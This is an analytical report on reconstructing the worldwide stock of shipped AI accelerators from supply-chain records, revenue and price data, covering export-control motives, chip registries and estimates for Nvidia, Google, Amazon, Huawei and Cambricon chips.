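# Reconstructing the installed base of shipped AI accelerators from supply-chain records

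## Deciding what to count and finding who keeps records of it

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors for training or running AI models in data centers. Their makers have shipped millions of them since 2022, but nobody kept a register of where they went. Reconstructing the installed base means using manufacturing and trade records to estimate how many shipped accelerators still exist in usable form and then, as far as the records allow, who has them and where. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put the total in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. This figure dates quickly because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chips from the last two years therefore make up most of the total.

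### Why anyone wants an inventory

Chip owners have no general duty to report where their chips are or who buys them next. In the United States, the pressing reason to find out is export enforcement. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some chips get there through diversion to a buyer or country other than the one declared at sale. The think tank CNAS, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), found that neither the chip companies nor the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has a clear picture of the scale and geography of this trade. It proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

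Congress is considering a similar measure, the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. In November negotiators were still discussing the act as part of the annual defense bill. On December 3 Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now backs a slate of chip restrictions for that bill.

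Such rules apply only to events after they take effect. Under the wording Rehman quotes, an H100 that has been in a Malaysian rack since 2024 would come under the duty only when someone moved or resold it. A chip that never leaves the United States would not come under it at all, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there. Any registration scheme therefore needs an initial count of existing chips, which the law will not provide.

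Shavit (2023) made an earlier, arms-control version of the argument in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which examined how governments could check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. He proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for logs of what those chips had been running. Because inspectors can't sample a chip that is missing from their list, he also proposed a "chip owner directory". An international consortium would monitor the factories able to make suitable chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023. It would then track the silicon from one holder to the next, and the last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the consortium would record the chip's unique ID under that owner's name, and update the entry after a resale or a loss. During inspections,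 inspectors would also test the directory by comparing the serial number on each sampled chip with the one they had asked to see.

The inspections would require surprisingly few people. For a world with 10 million chips, Shavit calculated that about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This calculation assumes that the directory exists. Shavit offers no method for chips already sold and concedes that governments may be unable even to locate them. By Shavit's estimate, there were hundreds of thousands of these chips in 2023, and there are now many millions.

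Later proposals extend the directory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would also trace past chip purchases through the supply chain to check whether mandatory reporting had caught every chip. It argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds registries of what each chip is doing, though it warns that operators could probably falsify the simpler kind. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body would check that the chip is there by timing its replies to signals from servers at known locations. IAPS's *Location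 Verification for AI Chips* had earlier suggested location checks as a way to find stolen or missing chips.

### One H100 from the foundry to the data center

An H100 starts as one of about sixty rectangular dies on a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The factory's system tracks the wafer by its lot number. Until a part carries a physical mark, tracing its origin depends on accounting and good record-keeping, according to Onto Innovation, which makes chip-inspection equipment. The mark comes at wafer test, when a machine blows microscopic fuses in each die to give it a permanent ID. The blogger nacicankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this ID typically encodes the wafer lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. The title slightly overstates the evidence, because nacicankaya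 infers from industry practice that TSMC keeps the full list and cites no TSMC document.

A foundry's list of dies would show that a die exists but not where it is now. The customer's name beside the lot number can also mislead, since the customer may be buying for someone else. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats the allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

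After testing, the packaging plant saws the wafer apart and seals each working die into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. The plant's lot records link the die to the package. Contract manufacturers then solder the package onto a module, a small board with its own power circuitry, and mount eight modules on a shared baseboard. At this stage the H100 gets a part number, shared by all modules of the same type, and a serial number unique to that module. Nvidia needs both numbers to handle returns, so it has good reason to keep a record of them.

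Then Nvidia sells the board and issues an invoice that lists the part number, quantity, price and buyer. The buyer is often not the user, because Nvidia's direct customers include board makers, distributors and manufacturers that build servers to a client's order. Nvidia estimates in *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, that 76% of its data-center revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Using invoices to locate chips would therefore assign to Taiwan many that were meant for customers elsewhere.

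The server maker fits the eight-GPU board into a chassis with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is Nvidia's term for its accelerators.) Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, but Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that these brought in only about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the rest. The maker gives the chassis its own serial number and normally records which components went into it. This build record is useful because it can tie eight particular accelerators to one machine and, through the order, to a named customer.

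Some servers go straight from there to a cloud company. Others pass through multiple layers of distributors and resellers, according to CNAS. Each distributor or reseller writes its own invoice, and under current law a seller has some incentive to know as little as possible about the final owner. If the server crosses a border, a freight agent files a customs entry with the sender, the receiver, the value and the HS code, the international number for that type of goods. Customs entries seldom include serial numbers. At the data center, the owner's staff log the machine in an asset register, down to the rack. An investigator could answer nearly every question from that register, but it belongs to the owner, the one party whose help the reconstruction has to do without.

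*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report of about 600,000 Nvidia H200s, the H100's successor, in storage in Hong Kong and waiting to go to mainland China. These chips belong in the installed base because they have shipped and they work, even though they are not in a data center.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

The sensible unit to count is the finished package, however many dies it contains. "Chip" can mean either a die or a package, and confusing the two can double a count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI interprets this as 3 million packages, because each contains two dies and Huang was counting dies. Similarly, CNAS cites reports that TSMC made 2 to 3 million dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies and about 75% of the packages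 work, which leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million accelerators.

Packages differ widely in speed, so analysts also count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak of about 4,614 trillion such operations a second and the H100 about 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 2.3, so one million TPUv7s come to 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia slowed its H20 for the Chinese market to about 0.15 of an H100 on this measure, so the roughly 1 million H20s that analysts think it shipped in 2024 come to about 150,000 H100e.

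H100e is the better unit for estimating how much AI work a stock of hardware could do, although it is based on specifications and real performance can differ. Tracing hardware requires a count of chips, because serial numbers, customs entries and server slots all correspond to whole chips. Nobody can convert an H100e total back into chips without knowing the mix. For example, 3.3 million H100e might be 3.3 million H100s or 1.4 million TPUv7s. The two units can also give different growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much computing power. An investigator who took that doubling for a doubling of chips would overestimate how many chips there were to find.

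### Five levels of location

"Where are the chips?" has at least five kinds of answer, which differ in how precisely they place a chip:

- **World total.** The figure of 15 million H100e is of this kind. It places nothing.
- **Owner.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced estimates for the largest US cloud companies, for the AI developer xAI and for Chinese customers as a group.
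- **Country.** Epoch AI's customs-based estimate assigns about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 to China, including chips that China makes itself, alongside the 72% in the United States.
- **Site.** Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, again by Epoch AI's estimate.
- **Individual unit.** An inspector reads the serial number of one module in one rack.

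A cloud company has data centers in many countries, so even an excellent estimate of how many chips it owns may not show which countries they are in. A national total, in turn, doesn't identify the owners. The company that owns a chip may also not be the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

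Records are uneven in the same way, and one that is good at one level may be useless at the next. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is useful evidence about the two countries, but it doesn't identify any company or building. TSMC's list of die IDs, if it exists, would identify individual units but not their location.

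### What is available without the owner's help

Anyone can consult published records, such as company accounts, national trade statistics and some government procurement notices, and a patient investigator can learn a lot from them. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to map three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

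Commercial data firms also sell access to individual shipment records, which they collect from the customs authorities of some countries. Market analysts sell estimates of prices and volumes, and the published counts rely on these more than is obvious. For example, Epoch AI converts revenue into a number of chips using prices that draw on SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and on the bank HSBC.

Getting the remaining records requires a government or a court, unless the company that holds them shares them voluntarily. These records include most of those that could identify a single machine.

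| Record | Who holds it | What it identifies | Most useful level | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die ID list | TSMC, probably | One die, by lot, wafer and position | Unit, without a location | Government or court |
| Sales invoice | Nvidia | Part number, quantity, first buyer | Owner, if the buyer is the user | Government or court; revenue totals are public |
| Server build record | Server maker | The modules inside one chassis | Unit and first customer | Government or court |
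| Customs entry | Customs authority | Type of goods, value, sender, receiver | Country, sometimes owner | National totals are public; single entries are on sale for some countries |
| Asset register | Owner | Serial number and rack | Site and unit | Owner, or a court order |

Governments can also create evidence that no company has. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025) relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments under investigation. Trackers cover only a few shipments that are already under suspicion, and only while they are in transit.

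Nobody was monitoring the far larger number of remaining chips, so to trace them an investigator depends on old company files that nobody has altered. nacicankaya proposes an inexpensive safeguard for the foundry's list. TSMC would compute a cryptographic fingerprint of all its die IDs and publish only the fingerprint. The IDs would stay secret, but changing even one entry later would change the fingerprint, so an insider working for smugglers could not delete a batch without being detected.

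## Turning Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but only occasionally mentions how many accelerators it has sold. Dividing the revenue by an estimated average price gives an estimate of the number of chips. Nvidia is the place to start because it accounted for about half of the accelerators shipped by late 2025 and more than 66% of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

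Early public counts relied on much less evidence. In 2023 the market research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia had shipped more than 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of that year. Omdia assumed that an H100 with its heatsink weighed a little over 3 kilograms, which implies about 300,000 chips. If the typical unit weighed 2 kilograms, the same tonnage would imply 450,000. The estimate also fits badly with Nvidia's revenue. At about $30,000 each, 300,000 H100s would have brought in $9 billion. Epoch AI's tabulation puts revenue for Nvidia's whole data-center business at $10.3 billion in the quarter to July 2023, including networking equipment and older chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia shipped about 151,000 H100s from April to June 2023.

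### Four steps from revenue to chips

Epoch AI does the calculation separately for each chip model and each quarter:

**chips sold = Compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price**

The first term comes from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia divides its data-center revenue into Compute, which includes the accelerators, and Networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect them. Only Compute revenue matters for a chip count. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2025 mostly covers calendar 2024.

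| Period | Data-center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 (Feb 2022 – Jan 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2024 (Feb 2023 – Jan 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 (Feb 2024 – Jan 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2026, first three quarters (Feb – Oct 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Compute revenue over the whole period was $263.5 billion. Nvidia gave no explicit split for the first year, so Epoch AI assumed that Compute made up 75% of that year's data-center revenue. Nvidia also reports a separate segment called "Compute & Networking", which is easy to confuse with data-center revenue but is about 1% larger.

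Nvidia's sales have grown a great deal since October 2025. Kelly (2026), in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, reported that data-center revenue in the latest quarter, which ended in July 2026, was 117% higher than a year earlier. The year-earlier figure was about $41 billion, so the latest was about $89 billion, more than in fiscal 2023 and 2024 combined.

The next step is to remove software and cloud services, which Nvidia also books under Compute. They brought in about $2 billion in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion for Compute, and Epoch AI assigns 95–99% of Compute revenue to hardware. Removing cloud revenue leaves few chips out of the count, because Nvidia mostly runs its cloud service on hardware that it has sold to other companies and rents back.

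Splitting the rest by model takes more judgment. Nvidia publishes no consistent breakdown, but its executives describe the mix to investors, sometimes quite precisely. They said that by January 2023 the H100 was earning much more than its predecessor, the A100, and that by September 2023 the A100 was near the end of its run. Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of Compute revenue in the next quarter. For the A800, H800 and H20, the slower models Nvidia designed for China, Epoch AI can use China's share of sales as a guide. It groups some similar products, such as the H100 and H200, and leaves out minor ones.

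Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell in the product's first big quarter, the three months to late January 2025. Dividing that by about $37,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, gives 297,000 chips. Epoch AI publishes its counts by calendar quarter and assumes that sales run at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Roughly 70% of this fiscal quarter fell before New Year, which puts just over 200,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's database lists 201,198. The estimate isn't that precise, but leaving entries unrounded makes their totals a little more accurate.

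### What one chip costs

Price is the weakest input. Nvidia publishes no price list for its current accelerators, and large customers negotiate. Epoch AI collected prices from news reports and analysts and chose a range for each model:

| Chip | Reported prices per chip | Range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About $10,000 alone; $25,000 as part of a server at its 2020 launch | $10,000–15,000 |
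| H100 and H200 | $20,000–40,000 | $27,000–35,000 in 2022–23; $25,000–32,000 in 2024; $22,000–30,000 in 2025 |
| H20 | $12,000–15,000 | $10,000–15,000 in 2024; $10,000–13,000 in 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $30,000–40,000 alone; $36,000–49,000 as part of a rack | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | $42,000–55,000 as part of a rack | $38,000–49,000 |

Much of the spread in H100 price estimates comes from what each quoted price includes. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis priced the eight GPUs in an H100 server at $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server came to about $34,000 per GPU. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, but did not specify whether this meant the chip or its share of a server. By September 2024, after price cuts, SemiAnalysis estimated the price at $20,000 to $23,000. Prices are least certain for 2023, when H100s were reportedly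 scarce. Epoch AI found no other report from that time of a price as low as $24,000, which may have been available only to customers who bought the whole bundle.

H20 revenue is easier to convert into a number of chips because Reuters and others reported similar prices throughout 2024. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold roughly one million H20s that year for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's four quarterly entries for 2024 add up to 963,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the two estimates may share sources.

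We can estimate the price of a Blackwell chip from rack prices or from manufacturing cost. Most Blackwell chips come in the NVL72, a rack of 72. SemiAnalysis puts the rack's price at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, and HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Some of that money pays for networking equipment, so the price of the chip itself must be lower. For the second method, Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If Nvidia keeps 75–80% of the price as gross margin, the chip sells for $25,600 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this method less than the rack prices because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on this product. Epoch AI first arrived at a price of $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

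HSBC also quotes $60,000 to $70,000 for a "GB200 superchip", a board with two Blackwell packages and a CPU. Treating this as the price of one accelerator would halve the estimated number of chips.

### Checking the count for Hopper

Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200. It offers the best test of the method because Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed both how many Hopper chips had been sold and the revenue from them. In late 2025 he said that sales through October, excluding China, were 4 million chips and $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 a chip.

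Epoch AI's model assigns about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips. At $25,000 each this would buy 5 million, which nobody would round down to 4 million. At about $30,000 the sum is

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips.

The full model, which uses a different price range for each year, gives 4.3 million chips. The chip counts agree to within about 8%, but the revenue figures are $26 billion apart. Huang's rounding could explain some of that gap. The $126 billion may also include server parts, other products, or revenue from the A100 or Blackwell.

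The match between Epoch AI's chip count and Huang's total of 4 million is weaker evidence than it looks. Reports put the H100's price at $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024, but Epoch AI set its price ranges for 2024 and 2025 higher, partly to allow for server parts and partly because of Huang's disclosure. Because Huang's total helped set the prices, it can't also confirm the count calculated from them. It seems better to take Huang's total as the count and use the revenue model for what he left out, such as the timing. Epoch AI's quarterly entries put about 3.6 million of the Hoppers before the end of 2024.

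### Checking the count for Blackwell

For Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025: 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. That is about 15% below Huang's figure of 6 million GPUs, which counts dies and so equals 3 million packages. The small print on his slide reads "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip" (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell), so a rack of 72 packages counts as 144 GPUs. Without that adjustment, the model would seem to have missed more than half of all Blackwells.

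Rounding doesn't explain this, as Epoch AI points out. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round sales down than up. Epoch AI suggests two main explanations but doesn't pursue them further. Its numbers allow a rough test of each.

One possible explanation for the gap between 2.54 million and 3 million chips is that the model's assumed prices are too high. At mid-range prices, 2.54 million chips correspond to about $100 billion of revenue. For the same revenue to cover 3 million chips, the average price would have to be about $33,000, the bottom of the range for the B200. That could be the case if Nvidia sold many cheaper variants, such as the B100 or B200s outside the big racks, but the racks seem to make up most of the sales.

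The other possible error is that the model counts some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. Moving $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would account for the missing 460,000 Blackwells. It would also cut Hopper revenue to $108 billion, much closer to Huang's $100 billion and equal to exactly 4 million Hoppers at $27,000 each. All of Huang's figures would then fit. But Nvidia's comments on the revenue split in 2025 were fairly specific, which leaves little room for an $18 billion mistake. The most likely explanation may be a combination of both errors.

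Nvidia's statements about racks also favor the higher count. Nvidia said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. If they kept up that pace from May to October, they installed about 1.9 million chips. Adding 300,000 for the quarter to January and perhaps 670,000 for the quarter to April, based on Blackwell's share of revenue, brings the total close to 2.9 million, not counting smaller customers.

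The model gives 6.84 million chips for both generations combined, 2% below Huang's figure of 7 million. Revenue wrongly assigned to one generation is missing from the other, so errors in dividing revenue between the two largely cancel in the total.

### How far the answer moves

The Hopper calculation is a good place to see which assumptions matter. Every row below starts from the same $126 billion:

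| Assumption | Hopper chips |
|---|---|
| Average price of $22,000 | 5.7 million |
| Average price of $25,000 | 5.0 million |
| Average price of $30,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average price of $35,000 | 3.6 million |
| Chip price of $25,000, with a fifth of revenue from whole servers | 4.8 million |
| Chip price of $25,000, with all revenue from whole servers | 3.7 million |
| H100s at $28,000 and no H200s | 4.5 million |
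| H100s at $28,000 and H200s at $32,000, in equal numbers | 4.2 million |
| Average price of $30,000, after removing $3 billion for the L40 | 4.1 million |

Price dominates. Prices that somebody has seriously proposed are enough to move the count by 2 million chips.

The share of whole servers matters because Nvidia earns more per chip from a server than from GPUs sold alone. SemiAnalysis's estimate implies a premium of about 38% over the eight GPUs. If whole servers make up about a fifth of revenue, the extra parts would account for 5% to 6% of the total. This is probably an overestimate, since Nvidia books some of those parts under Networking. The servers-only row shows the limiting case.

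The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the manufacturing cost. Nvidia's gross margin is about three-quarters of its selling price, so the extra memory would raise the price by about $4,000. In 2024 SemiAnalysis listed both chips at $24,000, which looks like rounding. Nvidia never published the split between H100 and H200 sales, although at least one analyst expected H200s to make up most Hopper sales from the middle of that year.

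Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a lesser data-center chip from 2023, to zero, and so in effect counts its revenue as H100 revenue. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to $3 billion for 2023. Actual sales would have to have been several times higher to explain most of the $26 billion Hopper discrepancy, which Epoch AI finds implausible.

Splitting revenue by model matters less for estimating total computing power than for counting particular models. In 2024 Epoch AI published a cruder estimate that treated every Nvidia accelerator sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100. Epoch started with $111 billion of data-center revenue from early 2022 to July 2024, attributed 80–85% of it to accelerators, and arrived at about 3 million H100e. The newer model-by-model entries total about 2.9 million H100e over the same period. The cruder method does worse at counting actual H100s and H200s.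 It implies about 2.8 million, compared with 2.4 million in the newer entries, so an investigator looking for particular machines needs the split by model.

### From ranges to an interval

The table changes one assumption at a time, but all of them are uncertain at once. Epoch AI handles this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time picking a random value for every input from its range. One draw might combine $130 billion of Hopper revenue with a price of $28,000 per chip and give 4.6 million chips. Another might combine $120 billion with $33,000 and give 3.6 million. The middle result, the median, is the best estimate, and the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results is the 90% interval.

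Epoch AI's median estimate for H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023 is 422,000 chips, with an interval from 356,000 to 501,000. That year's price range, $27,000 to $35,000, would alone put the ends of the interval about 14% from the middle. The full interval reaches 16% below the median and 19% above it, so price accounts for most of the uncertainty. The interval is narrower than for most chips in the database, where Epoch AI says the top is typically twice the bottom.

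The quarterly entries for 2024 sum to 2.67 million H100s and H200s. If the errors in each quarter were independent, overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel, and the interval for the year would be about 2.5 to 2.9 million. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the interval would be 2.3 to 3.1 million. The right interval is probably closer to the wider one, because a mistaken price is likely to be wrong in the same direction all year.

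A simulation also can't detect that someone has set a range too high or too low. Huang's figure of 3 million Blackwells is 18% above the model's, which would put it at about the edge of the interval for a typical quarter of H100 sales. One such miss in two tests is a reason to treat the published intervals as slightly too narrow, though it isn't a serious failure.

### The world total

The world total also includes other chipmakers, whose products mostly have no public price and need other methods. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, more than half of them in 2025 alone, though not all were running yet. This estimate replaces its January 2026 figure of more than 15 million, which seems to have covered sales only up to about the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates about 16 million for that point.

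The number of physical chips was also about 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chips much slower than an H100, such as A100s and most of Google's older TPUs, happened to offset the faster Blackwells. The two numbers will diverge as newer chips make up more of the total.

They have probably separated already. The figures for late 2025 imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of the year. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers sold another 19 million or so in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to nearly 40 million by the end of September. This is only an extrapolation, and Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth, though they are not statistically significant. It also notes that Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by July 2026. Once Nvidia does, the calculation will need a price for Rubin too.

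The total counts Nvidia's chips only from 2022, and other designers' chips only from later dates. It omits smaller designers, which Epoch AI judges together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It also includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped. Because sales are growing so fast, none of this changes the total much.

The larger limitation is that revenue gives almost no information about where the chips are. The only clues are the model names, because Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for Chinese customers. Epoch AI's entries for these three add up to about 1.2 million chips by the end of 2024. Huang's totals exclude China, but they can exclude only the sales that Nvidia knew were going there. His 4 million would still include an H100 that a reseller in Malaysia bought in 2024 and sent on to Shenzhen without Nvidia's knowledge.

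## Counting chips that have no public price

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, and Chinese chipmakers sell in a market where little data is published. Estimating their chip counts by dividing revenue by price, as for Nvidia, therefore requires a substitute for revenue, price or both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales database uses a cost model for Google, a company statement for Amazon, other analysts' counts for Huawei, and an annual report for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer.

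| Chip | Latest count | Epoch AI's stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | About 800,000 shipped in Q3 2026 | For Q1 2026, a 90% interval of 261,000–628,000 around 441,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million by the end of 2025, plus a projected 390,000 in Q1 2026 | About 10% either way; 30% for the projection |
| Huawei Ascend | 800,000 in 2025 and a projected 1.5 million in 2026 | Calls its intervals for past units "relatively unprincipled" |
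| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | About 110,000 in 2025 | No interval for units; the chip's speed is uncertain |

### Google's TPU

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Google's spending is therefore part of Broadcom's revenue. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips, including networking chips. Its executives said custom accelerators made up 65–70% of AI revenue, which comes to $8–8.5 billion. The other main customer was Meta, which spent $987 million with Broadcom. Meta reported the figure because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for Google.

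Epoch AI builds the price from the cost of the logic die, the memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and power parts. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin it sells for $12,500. At 50% the price would be $10,000, and at 65% about $14,300. Tan has only hinted at the margin, which the bank UBS estimated at 55%. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000.

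In fiscal 2024 Google mostly bought the v5e, at about $2,700, and the larger v5p, at about $6,000. With the mix Epoch AI assumes, the average price was about $3,500, so $7.25 billion bought about 2.1 million chips.

Google doesn't publish the mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI estimates it, relying heavily on conversations with experts. The mix matters because a billion dollars buys 370,000 v5es or 83,000 v7s, but the v7s have more than twice the total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a January 2026 revision moved production of newer TPUs earlier and lowered Broadcom's assumed margin. The estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%.

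*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Venkat Somala and Josh You, puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. That averages 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a v7, so few of the shipped chips can have been older, slower models.

TPU revenue has become harder to isolate since 2024. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* relays Tan's statement that Broadcom is now also shipping TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, so subtracting one disclosed customer no longer isolates TPU revenue. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, began in the same quarter, and the 8i needs a separate cost estimate.

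### Amazon's Trainium

In February 2026 Amazon said that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI uses this figure as the count for the end of 2025. Amazon may have counted only chips that were already running, which would leave out some that had been delivered, and the figure may include chips delivered between New Year and early February.

Epoch AI had previously estimated the number of Trainium2s from the data centers that housed them. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held about 714,000 at the end of 2025 and one in Madison, Mississippi, about 320,000, so the total was at least roughly 1 million. To estimate the full total, Epoch AI guessed that these sites held 70–85% of the Trainium2s Anthropic used and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. Its simulation of these ranges gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval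 from 1.3 to 2.7 million.

In January 2026 Epoch AI's published estimate was even higher, at 2.5 million, and Epoch AI noted in its database that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon's statement came out a few days later, and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million. The floor still looks sound, but the error came from scaling it up, since the two sites apparently held about 74% of all Trainium2s, close to the 77% that the top of both ranges would give.

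A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power, so 1.4 million come to roughly 930,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it found too little evidence for it. Its estimate for Amazon's older chips ranges from 200,000 to 1 million for 2024, but these chips are so slow that even 1 million would supply only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips.

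### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei's count comes from comparing other people's estimates. For 2025, Epoch AI had figures from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department:

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – |
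| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because SemiAnalysis's work is more detailed. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. The mix of models also affects total computing power, because a 910C is worth about 0.77 H100e and a 910B about 0.35. Bernstein's total is 13% below SemiAnalysis's in chips but about 30% below it in computing power. Epoch AI's estimate is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 450,000 to 620,000.

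For 2026, Epoch AI projects 1.5 million Ascends, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. It adds up the chips that each source of memory could support, and the total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's expectations. The two figures aren't fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 units of the 950PR model, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

Cambricon is a much easier case. It is listed in Shanghai, and its 2025 annual report gives total sales of 117,436 chips. Some of these are small chips for use outside data centers. Their 2025 revenue was 3.39 million yuan, which implies about 7,200 units at the 2024 average of about 471 yuan each. Epoch AI subtracts them to estimate sales of 110,232 Siyuan 590s. If Cambricon had sold as many small chips as in 2024, about 13,900, the estimate would fall by only 6%.

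Dividing revenue by units gives a price of about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500, just below the market price of 60,000–80,000 yuan given in press reports. The conversion to H100e is less certain because sources disagree about the chip's speed. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.26 H100e per chip, the year's sales come to about 29,000 H100e. According to Bloomberg, Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips.

### The ceiling set by components

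Every leading accelerator needs a logic die cut from a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. TSMC's version of that packaging, called CoWoS, mounts them on a shared base that is itself made on a wafer. No designer can ship more chips than these supplies allow, whatever the revenue model gives:

**maximum chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield**

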